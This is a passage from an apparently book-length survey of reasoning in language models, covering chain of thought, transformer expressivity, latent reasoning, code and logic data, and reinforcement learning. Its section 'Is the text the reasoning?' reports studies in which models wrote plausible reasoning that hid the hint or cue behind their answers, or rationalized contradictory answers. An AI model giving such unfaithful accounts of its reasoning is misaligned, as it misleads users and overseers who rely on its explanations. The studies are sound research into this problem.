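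| Prediction or criticism | Date | Test | Outcome | Hand-written logic in the successful system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-down knowledge is the likeliest way to resolve pronouns (Levesque and colleagues) | 2012 | Winograd sentences | Language model reached 90.1% in 2019 | No |
| Deep learning has no obvious way to make logical inferences (Marcus) | 2012 | None named | No agreed way to score it | Not applicable |
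| Other techniques must supplement deep learning (Marcus) | 2018 | Eighth-grade science, among others | Aristo reached 91.6% in 2019 | Some, but a language model alone got about 88% |
| Deep learning has no obvious way to take in basic facts (Marcus) | 2018 | None named | Language models learned many facts from text, unreliably | No |
| Standard networks do not combine known words systematically (Lake and Baroni) | 2018 | SCAN | Solved in several ways from 2020 to 2023 | Yes in 2020; a small script in 2022; no in 2023, when the length test remained unsolved |
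| Networks need deliberate reasoning, but not classical symbolic AI (Bengio) | 2019 | None named | Depends on later work with written-out reasoning | Not applicable |
| Deep learning is hitting a wall and needs symbols (Marcus) | March 2022 | NetHack, among other examples | Broad forecast failed; language models were still very weak at NetHack in 2024 | Yes, in the 2021 NetHack winner |
| Image models will not compose scenes correctly by June 2025 (Vitor) | June 2022 | Five prompts | Vitor lost in 2025 | None known |
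| Only symbolic dialogue and reasoning systems are truly competent (University of Rochester) | November 2022 | None named | ChatGPT overturned the part about dialogue nine days later | No |
| Errors will overwhelm models on long calculations (Dziri and colleagues) | 2023 | Multiplication | A small model learned nine-digit multiplication in 2024; unlimited length remains unsolved | Only in the program that generated the training examples |

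## Chain of thought: why written-out steps help

Zhou's success on SCAN and Deng's on multiplication both depended on written-out steps, which BERT did not have when it failed at deduction. In 2021 and 2022, researchers turned written steps into a general method that did not change the network's design. If the steps help because they are logical, critics were right that networks lacked logic, but if they help by giving a network more time to compute, networks may have lacked that time instead.

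### Three ways to get a model to show its work

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) taught language models to add by writing out each column and its carry in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. They trained models with 2 million to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while even the largest model without one failed. On numbers with nine or ten digits, which were not in the training data, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones.

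Scratchpads also helped a much larger model predict the output of short computer programs. After training on artificial programs, it got 20% right when it answered directly and 41.5% when it first wrote down the value of every variable after each line. But when Nye and colleagues trained it on only 374 programs written by people, it got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without one. A model also has to learn to write the steps, and a wrong step can lead it to miss an answer it might otherwise have guessed.

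Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompting instead of training. They put eight word problems into the prompt, each with a solution in ordinary sentences, followed by a new question. The model imitated the format and wrote out its own solution before giving the answer. The results below are for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

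| Model | Weights | Examples with answers only | Examples with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion (presumed) | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion (presumed) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did slightly worse with them than without them. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion weights. That threshold applied to the models of 2022 and the way developers trained them, and it no longer holds. In 2024 Meta reported 84.5% on GSM8K for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Some GSM8K problems had leaked into training data by then, which may explain part of the gain but is unlikely to explain all of it.

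In the same experiments, Wei and colleagues had a conventional program recalculate every equation in the models' written steps. This raised the largest PaLM model's score from 56.9% to 58.6%, whereas writing out the steps had added 39 points. For this model, the strongest, setting up the calculation was much harder than doing the arithmetic. LaMDA, which was worse at arithmetic, gained more on an easier set of problems, rising from 57.9% to 69.3%.

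In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked it for the final answer. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set. The model still did better on GSM8K with eight worked examples, scoring 48.7%. The gain depended on adding a sentence that encouraged reasoning. With "Don't think. Just feel." the model scored 18.8% on MultiArith, and with "Abrakadabra!" it scored 15.5%. Thinking step by step did not improve its scores on common-sense questions.

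The five-word prompt "Let's think step by step" contains no method for solving word problems. GPT-3 had already learned to write useful steps, presumably from the many solutions and explanations that people had put on the web. If so, people had written out the logic for one another, and training on it enabled GPT-3 to produce similar steps when prompted.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer processes its input in layers. Each layer lets every position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, then transforms the result. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses all 96 whether the question is 2 + 2 or a page of algebra. A longer question adds more parallel work but no more layers. Since a layer can use only the results of the layers below it, a calculation in which each operation depends on the previous one may need more layers than the model has.

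Writing removes this limit. When the model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), the token becomes part of the input for another pass. A result from the top layer is then available at the bottom. With L layers and T written tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows to roughly

L × (T + 1)

Writing fifty tokens of working before the answer raises the number of layers GPT-3 can run in sequence from 96 to 4,896. Only the token goes from the top layer back to the bottom one, so the model has to write out any result it needs for the next pass.

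Suppose five cups in a row cover the balls A, B, C, D and E. Someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4. A model that writes out its steps can record the row after each swap:

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

Each row depends only on the row above and one swap, so a few layers can compute it. A thousand swaps need a thousand rows, but no row is harder to compute than the others.

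Without written rows, the model must get from the list of swaps to the final row in one pass. Instead of applying the swaps one at a time, it could merge neighboring swaps into single rearrangements, all pairs at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take only ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, while a network's depth is fixed. For three or four balls, there is a method that works in a fixed number of layers for sequences of any length. Nobody has found one for five or more balls, and most theorists believe that none exists.

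Theorists describe a single pass through a transformer as a shallow circuit. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a manageable number of gates, where each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or "majority". A majority gate turns on when at least half of its inputs are on, much like the threshold neurons of 1943. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarizes earlier proofs that a transformer that answers at once cannot solve any problem outside this class. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for transformers that store every number with a fixed number of digits. These transformers cannot make full use of majority gates.

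Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much the written steps add. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the case in the last row.

| Number of written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Whatever a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including the five cups |
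| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | With all such powers allowed, exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and theorists usually treat it as meaning "feasible". In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. Li and colleagues similarly proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, because each token can record the output of one gate.

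Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, compared direct answers with written-out solutions in school mathematics. Their problems were arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. They proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer such problems directly at every length unless its width grows impractically fast. But five layers of constant width are enough to write out the solution to an expression of any length, simplifying one operation at a time. They also trained transformers on these problems and on two standard programming exercises. In most cases, models that answered directly were right less than 60% of the time, while models trained on written solutions solved the problems and handled somewhat longer inputs than they had trained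 on.

The experiments by Li and colleagues are a sharper test because they included a problem that does not need serial work: finding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A single-layer transformer solved it without written steps. Written steps helped with the serial problems, as the theory predicts. For tracking rearrangements, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, a transformer without written steps needed great depth or failed, while a shallow one succeeded with them.

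These theorems have limits. The separations rest on unproved conjectures that almost all complexity theorists accept. The result on polynomial time assumes idealized attention and a slightly modified transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running so many passes of a large model is probably impractical. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and BERT's failure at deduction showed that training may not find them. The theorems also can't explain every failure. On a test of tracking three shuffled objects, Kojima and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 31.3% without steps, about what guessing would give, and 52.4% with them. A fixed number of layers is enough in theory to track three objects, so GPT-3 had not learned a good method.

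This partly supports the critics. A network that has to answer at once can't carry out steps in order and keep the results, as step-by-step procedures do. Logic needs this ability, but so do cooking and bookkeeping. Feeding the network's output back to it as input provided the ability without adding any rules of inference.

### Logic, or just more computation?

If written steps help only because they give the model extra passes through the network, meaningless text should help as much. Wei and colleagues tested this by having LaMDA write dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation for the problem. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% for a direct answer and 14.3% with real steps. Writing the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. The steps therefore helped only when they had content and came before the answer. LaMDA had not been trained to use dots, though, so the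 experiment could not show whether a network might learn to use them.

Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in 2024 that a transformer can benefit from writing meaningless dots before its answer. They trained a small transformer from scratch to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. On lists of twelve, it was right about two thirds of the time when it answered immediately and essentially always when it could write dots first. The dots gave it more positions to compute in parallel, so it could check many triples at once. They did not allow a longer chain of dependent operations, because a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer. In theory, a transformer with dots stays within TC⁰. Learning to use the dots was also hard, since training had to include written solutions whose parts did not depend on one another.

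Large models seem to have learned, without special training, to get some benefit from extra text that adds no information. In late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without writing out any steps, and it got 45% right. When he put a long row of counting numbers between the question and the answer, it got 51%. The extra computation helped, but the gain was small compared with the gains from written steps.

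Other experiments tested whether the reasoning in worked examples has to be valid. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the examples for a set of difficult language-model tests so that their reasoning was invalid. A model given these examples did almost as well as one given valid ones, and clearly better than one given examples with only answers. Boshi Wang and colleagues had already found that invalid examples gave 80–90% of the benefit of valid ones on math and factual questions. Having steps that were relevant to the question and in a sensible order mattered more than having valid ones.

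These findings show that people don't have to put valid logic in the prompt, but they leave open whether the model's own steps have to be valid. The invalid reasoning was in the examples that people supplied, and the solutions the model then wrote were mostly coherent, as Wang's group pointed out. Kojima and colleagues had shown that a model needs no examples, so bad ones may do little harm as long as they show that an answer should come after some working.

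A group around Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a prominent skeptic about reasoning in language models, went further in 2025 by corrupting the training data. They trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. For one model, each training example included a record of how A*, a classic search algorithm, had solved that maze. For another, each maze came with the record for a different maze, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem, though the final path was correct. Both models solved about half of new mazes from the same generator. On mazes from other generators, the model trained on mismatched records often did better, and models trained without any records did much worse.

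This is the strongest evidence that intermediate text can help without meaning what it appears to mean, but it comes from small networks trained only on mazes, and their text was a rigid list of search operations. It is unclear how much of it applies to a model that explains an algebra problem in English. Dacheng Li and colleagues at Berkeley ran a comparable experiment, training a model with 32 billion weights on 17,000 long written solutions to math and programming problems. Training only on solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by just 3.2 percentage points, while shuffling or deleting steps did much more damage. A solution with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of sound steps that build on one another, but shuffling breaks that order. For large models, the connections between steps seem to matter, even if many individual steps can be wrong.

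*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of such results. It proposes that asking for steps constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training, without reasoning abstractly. This distinction is not clear-cut, because a model that correctly imitates the procedure for the five cups, on a sequence of swaps that nobody has written down before, has tracked the balls. The theory also predicts failure on unfamiliar problems, which can be tested, and here it has some support. Wei and colleagues showed the largest PaLM model how to join the last letters of two words. It did this almost perfectly, and it got 94.8% right with three words but only 63% with four. If each word had carried the same independent risk of error, the score with four would have been about 93%. The model had learned to go beyond two words, but it had not fully learned the general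 rule. When it answered directly, without writing out steps, it failed almost completely with both three and four words.

### Is the text the reasoning?

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that chain of thought is at least analogous to thinking out loud, where a person uses each spoken step to reach the next. But a model could also reach an answer during its first pass and then write an argument for it, just as people sometimes justify a choice they made for other reasons.

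In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written steps can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model multiple-choice questions, preceded by solved examples. In one version, the right answer in the examples was always (A). In another, the user mentioned a preferred answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer the cue had favored, and only one mentioned the cue.

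Anthropic tried the same idea in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train by reward to write long chains of thought. Its researchers slipped hints into questions. In the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also rationalize without hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or older than another, and then asked the reverse. Sometimes a model answered "yes" both times and gave an argument for each answer. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent in this way on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long written reasoning on 0.04%.

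So the text can leave out something that determined the answer and may still help produce that answer. A student may copy the result of a difficult step from a neighbor, not mention it, and still need the rest of the written calculation to finish. A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. Cutting it short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. The written steps therefore had a substantial effect on the algebra answers and little effect on the science answers.

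The theory of serial computation suggests why. A model has to write out its intermediate results only when it cannot reach the answer in one pass. Otherwise, the steps are optional and may be an afterthought. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in August 2025 by replacing Anthropic's simple hints with clues that were hard to decode. Models that could not use a clue without writing out the decoding nearly always wrote it out. Whether the text is the reasoning therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model, and a stronger model can do more in a single pass.

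Even when a model's answer depends on its written steps, a reader may misunderstand them. The maze solvers depended on their intermediate tokens, yet those tokens described a search of a different maze, so steps can be useful without being meaningful. Nobody has shown that a large language model does anything this extreme when it solves a problem in ordinary English.

### Steps without words

If written steps help because they are in explicit language, a network that takes its extra steps in internal vectors should do worse than one that writes them out. Deng's multiplication network was already a hint that this might be wrong, because it needed written steps during training but could later multiply without them. From late 2024, several groups built models to test the prediction.

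In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the vector from a model's top layer straight to its bottom layer instead of having the model write a word and read it back in. They first trained GPT-2, a small model, on examples with written steps, then replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA, a test of finding chains of facts |
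|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's gradual training, but no vectors at the end | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On math problems, reasoning in vectors was clearly better than answering directly but not as good as reasoning in words, though it took about a third as many steps. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attributed this to a vector's ability to keep several possible paths open, while a sentence commits the model to one. The ablations in the last two rows make it doubtful that this explains the scores. A model that went through the same gradual training but answered without vectors did nearly as well. Most of the gain on ProsQA therefore came from the training, which had started from written logic.

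Another approach is to reuse layers. In February 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues released a model with 3.5 billion weights that can send its vectors through the same block of layers any number of times before it writes a word. More loops improved its scores on several reasoning tests. But when Wenquan Lu and colleagues later tested it on arithmetic problems without written steps, extra loops helped little, and it remained far behind models that wrote out their work. They also found little sign of a hidden chain of thought that a person could decode. Later in 2025 Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained looped models called Ouro on far more text. With up to 2.6 billion weights, these matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. Zhu's group attributed the advantage to better use of knowledge, since the looped models did not store more of it.

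*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that a looped transformer can carry out every deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations, and that it needs fewer iterations for some problems. This theoretical result and Coconut's results on math problems are good evidence that explicit language is not essential to multi-step reasoning in networks. Critics can still make a weaker claim, because the most successful vector methods on hard problems learned from text in which people or programs had spelled out the steps.

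Words have nevertheless remained the standard. In July 2026 Keller and Eisenmann, in *Understanding Large Language Models*, still described reasoning models as systems that produce a sequence of tokens before they respond. One reason is convenience, since the web is full of written reasoning to imitate and contains no vectors. Another may be accuracy. Nye and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that writing a token forces a network to commit to one value. If its internal value for a carried digit is nearly but not exactly 1, writing "1" removes the error, while a vector passes it on to the next step. This is an old argument for symbols, and it applies even when a network learned to use them without being given the rules. However, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a written workspace becomes hard to use reliably as it grows.

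## Code and logic problems in the training data

The prompt "Let's think step by step" works only if a model has already learned from its training data how to write useful steps. In December 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot suggested in a blog post that models had learned this from computer code. If they were right, developers had been adding logic to their models almost by accident, because every program is an explicit procedure.

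### The conjecture of 2022

The post, reprinted as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), compared successive OpenAI models. The original GPT-3 of 2020 had not been trained on code and could not use chain of thought. A later version had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers, but it still gained little from writing out steps. Code-davinci-002, the model that solved SCAN, had been trained on both text and code and was the best of the family at multi-step problems. The post also gave an intuitive reason why code might help. A program breaks a task into small steps, and a model writing one has to keep track of distant things, such as a bracket opened many lines earlier.

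Fu, Peng and Khot described all this as correlation and wrote that there was "still no hard evidence". Within days, Liang (2022) announced without this caveat in *Last Week in AI #198* that "Language models learn to reason from code".

Comparing public models could not settle the question. The post argued that code-davinci-002 was probably not built from the original GPT-3, because its training data ran to 2021 and it could read a much longer text at once. Code was therefore only one of several differences between the two models. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) points out a similar problem with open models. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with additional training on code, so it has also seen more data in total. A fair test requires training models from scratch on mixtures that differ only in code.

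### Models trained with and without code

The newest large test of this kind contradicts the conjecture. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, assembled about 10 trillion tokens of training data and separated standalone programs from texts that mix code with explanation. They then removed only the standalone programs and replaced them with more of everything else. Models trained with the programs were far better at programming than models trained without them, but in the main comparison they scored on average 14.38% lower, in relative terms, on mathematics tests. They scored 22.64% lower on the fairly hard MATH test and 0.4% higher on grade-school problems.

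Despite that average, the evidence that code harms mathematics is mixed. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, and all four did better on MATH problems when trained without code. A model with 5 billion weights scored 45.4% without it and 38.0% with it. But on OlympiadBench, a harder test on which the main comparison had shown a loss of 47.16%, all four did better with code. The safer conclusion is that standalone programs do not improve reasoning in general.

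Three earlier studies were more favorable to code. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, added Python code to the training data of a Chinese language model and reported better results on four reasoning tests outside programming. The gains were small. On the logic test, all scores are multiples of 1/22, so the rise from 36.4% to 40.9% looks like one more correct answer. Petty and colleagues note that the model with code also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with 26.5 billion.

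Ma and colleagues also gave both models a written explanation along with each question, which comes close to testing the link with chain of thought. The explanations raised the text-only model's scores on two tests by 23 and 37 points, and the scores of the model trained on code by 24 and 37. Training on code made almost no difference to how much a model gained from written reasoning, though the models only had to read the reasoning, not write it. Adding code during instruction tuning instead raised some scores and lowered others, and the researchers concluded that code is more useful in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

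In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) varied the share of code in the training data but kept the total amount of training fixed. Reasoning scores were highest with 25% code, a relative gain of 3.4% over a model trained on none. Knowledge of facts was 3.4% worse at that share and 31% worse with 75% code. The order of training mattered more than the share. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text beat a text-only model on reasoning by 8.8%. However, a fifth of the "code" in that first stage was markup, such as web pages and formatted documents, which contain much ordinary prose. Zhao and colleagues think this explains part of the disagreement.

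Petty and colleagues found that the effect of code depends on the task. In one of their tests, a model translates sentences into a formal notation, so that "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes an expression with "hedgehog" as the agent. Some test sentences use a word as the subject that appeared only as an object in training, which tests systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. In others, a phrase like "on the mat" describes the subject, though such phrases described only objects in training. More code improved performance on these tests, most clearly on the second kind of sentence in a simplified notation. There, the trend implied a gain of about 15 percentage points in accuracy as the share of code rose from 0 to 100%. Better formatting alone does not explain the improvement, because code did not generally make the models better at balancing parentheses.

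Adding code to the training data also improved arithmetic, up to a share of 40–50% when the total amount of data was fixed. But the models got worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at understanding what a speaker implies, and at general knowledge. Whatever they learned about combining parts helped mainly when the output looked like code. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, more code widened the spread of results and raised the best ones, but the average did not change by a statistically significant amount.

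| Study | Weights in the models | Code in the training data | What stayed fixed | Effect outside programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion | None or about a third, by file size | Model size and amount of text, but not total data | 0.1 to 4.5 points better on four reasoning tests |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | 470 million and 2.8 billion | 0–100% | Total data | Reasoning up to 8.8% better; facts worse with much code |
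| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 0–90%, or 0–50% | Total data, or amount of ordinary text | Better at arithmetic and formal output; worse at language and facts |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 billion, 5 billion and several models that use only some of their weights for each token | Standalone programs present or absent | Total data; texts mixing code and prose stayed in | Mathematics 14.38% worse in the main comparison |

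### Which part of the code helps

Besides being logical, code is cleaner than ordinary web text, has longer dependencies, and often comes with an explanation of how to solve a problem. Aryabumi and colleagues found that the quality of the code had a large effect. In models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the web code with formally verified Python exercises improved reasoning in ordinary language by 9%. Both sets were code, so the presence of explicit procedures cannot explain the difference.

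In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) damaged code to find out which of its features matter. They trained existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on programming answers in which they removed the spaces, renamed the variables, replaced keywords with nonsense words or swapped the comments. Damage to the structure generally hurt more than damage to the meaning. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and even code with misleading comments remained competitive as long as it looked regular. This resembles the finding that invalid worked examples in a prompt help almost as much as valid ones. A model may benefit from an orderly layout of steps even when it learns little from their logic.

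Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same kind of order in mathematical writing. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text, ran it on their mathematics data, and replaced some of the other passages with the most code-like ones. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% overall, though they fell by 6.29% on grade-school problems. The selected passages contained more steps and were about five times as long as those in a standard collection of mathematics problems, so the benefit may have come from fuller worked solutions.

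Other evidence favors worked solutions. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports a 28.4% gain in mathematics from including reasoning-style data in a trillion-token pretraining run. Such data cannot replace all other data, however. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to follow chains of facts and found that a mixture of single facts and worked chains beat either alone. Longer chains required a larger share of single facts, because each chain uses more of the training budget.

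### A corpus of generated deductions

If orderly steps are what helps, a program can produce them in any quantity without the rest of what code contains. In 2024 Terufumi Morishita and colleagues at Hitachi did this with formal logic. Their program first builds a proof out of symbols and then translates it into English. An item in this style might come about as follows:

1. The program picks a conclusion, R, and a rule that could produce it: from Q and "if Q then R", conclude R.
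2. It gives Q a proof of its own, from P and "if P then Q". The starting facts are now P and the two if-statements.
3. It adds a distractor, such as "if S then R", which looks relevant but is useless because nothing establishes S.
4. It replaces the letters with arbitrary phrases. P becomes "the kettle is feudal", Q "the kettle is nocturnal", R "the kettle sings" and S "the kettle is magnetic".

The model receives the shuffled facts and has to output a proof and a label for whether "the kettle sings" follows. In other items the facts disprove the statement or leave it undecided. The facts are nonsense so that the model cannot answer using information about kettles from its earlier training. Morishita's group also varied the rules and the wording, because a model trained on one pattern too often may learn the pattern instead of the logic, as BERT did.

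The researchers gave existing language models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, extra training on this corpus. They reported gains of up to 30 points on logic tests, up to 10 on mathematics and programming, and 5 on BBH, a mixed collection of difficult tasks that includes several deduction puzzles. They had to use a training method that discourages large changes to the original weights, because learning the corpus's made-up facts can damage what a model knows about the world.

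This is better evidence for the value of logic than most of the work on code, because the corpus contains little besides logic. As in Deng's multiplication experiment, people wrote the rules only into the program that generates the data. The network learned to apply them from examples, which some critics had doubted it could do.

### Rewards for solving puzzles

From early 2025, researchers also used generated logic problems for reinforcement learning, which gives the model no worked proofs to imitate. In Logic-RL, Tian Xie and colleagues used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. But then his statement would be true and Ann would be a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a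 knave. A program can check all the combinations, four for two people and 128 for seven, and keep only puzzles with exactly one solution.

Xie and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights on about 5,000 such puzzles. It began to write longer solutions and check its own work, without having been given examples of how to do so. It also improved on mathematics competitions not included in its training, by 125% on AIME, a difficult American contest, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These gains are relative, and its initial AIME score was low.

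SynLogic, from Junteng Liu and colleagues, extended the method to 35 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and ciphers, and to a model with 32 billion weights. That model scored 6 points higher on BBEH, a harder successor to BBH, than a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Mixing the puzzles with mathematics and programming problems also made training on those subjects more efficient. The same month, researchers at ByteDance reported in Enigmata that training on puzzles improved the mathematics and science scores of even a much larger, already strong model.

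Some skill seems to transfer, but it is hard to say how much of it is logic. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 gained 21.4 points on a set of MATH problems when rewarded at random, compared with 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers. Other model families did not respond like this. Qwen had apparently learned useful habits in pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out. A rise in its mathematics scores after puzzle training is therefore weak evidence that the puzzles taught it anything about mathematics. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that pretraining data are generally too vast and uncontrolled to show which stage a behavior came from, so its experiments use chess, where the researchers control everything the model has seen.

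Transfer in the other direction is also limited. In a 2025 comparison of six subjects, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found that models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after reinforcement learning on other subjects, but needed training on logic puzzles to improve at those. If all these tasks drew on one general logical ability, practice in mathematics should have helped more with the puzzles.

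### Effects beside those of scale and reward

In Aryabumi and colleagues' experiments, making the models six times larger improved reasoning scores by 5–9%, about as much as the best use of code did. The gains are similar mostly because scores on these tests, which include sentence completion and simple question answering, change little at that model size whatever is done, rather than because code is powerful. The same increase in size nearly tripled the models' scores on factual knowledge, far more than any mixture of code did.

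On harder problems, scale and reinforcement learning have had much larger effects. When both wrote out their steps, the largest PaLM model beat the smallest by more than 50 points on grade-school mathematics. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. None of the controlled studies of code found a similarly large change in reasoning outside programming. In Zhao and colleagues' model with 5 billion weights, removing mathematical text also had a larger effect than removing code, lowering the score on MATH problems from 38.0% to 11.6%.

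Morishita's 30-point gain on logic tests is large, but those tests are close to the training material. The gains elsewhere are useful and fairly easy to obtain, since a program can generate unlimited new problems and check every answer. Neither these gains nor those from code amount to a major advance in general reasoning. The 2022 conjecture may still be partly right about GPT-3.5, whose training data OpenAI has not released, but code has since proved more clearly valuable for teaching models to write programs that a computer can run.

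## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

The puzzle experiments of 2025 used a training method that developers had already applied to mathematics on a much larger scale. This method rewards right answers without showing the model how to reason. Models trained this way have made the largest gains in reasoning since chain of thought, which challenges the view that people must build explicit logic into them.

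### From STaR to o1

Written steps help a model, but paying people to write thousands of worked solutions is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a language model write them instead:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write steps and an answer for every question in a large set.
2. Keep only the solutions that end in the right answer.
3. Train the original model on the solutions that remain.
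4. Start again with the newly trained model, and stop when the scores no longer rise.

The procedure doesn't check the reasoning steps. It assumes that reasoning that ends in a right answer is usually better than reasoning that doesn't. This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because failed solutions are discarded and don't affect the weights.

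In the loop, a question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data. To use such questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write steps leading to that answer, and removed the hint before training.

*STaR* used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it reached 72.5%, which was 12.5 points better than the same model trained to answer directly and about as good as a model thirty times larger. At first GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds of *STaR*'s loop, it got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers alone. The loop produces single solutions, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes how a similar loop could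 teach strategies for finding solutions.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model. OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model's scores rose with more training and more time to write before answering. It did not publish the algorithm. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, a December 2024 version of o1 solved 79.2% of the problems, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 9.3%.

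### How DeepSeek-R1 learned

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model along with its method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The most informative experiment concerns a preliminary model, R1-Zero. It started as a network that had only learned to predict text, and it received no worked solutions during the reinforcement learning. A short template told it to write its reasoning first and then its answer. For each question, training went as follows:

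1. The model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case.
2. A program checks each answer by rule. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the model's code on test cases. The model also earns a reward for following the format.
3. Each answer gets a score that depends on how the rest of the group did.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of the others.

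If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

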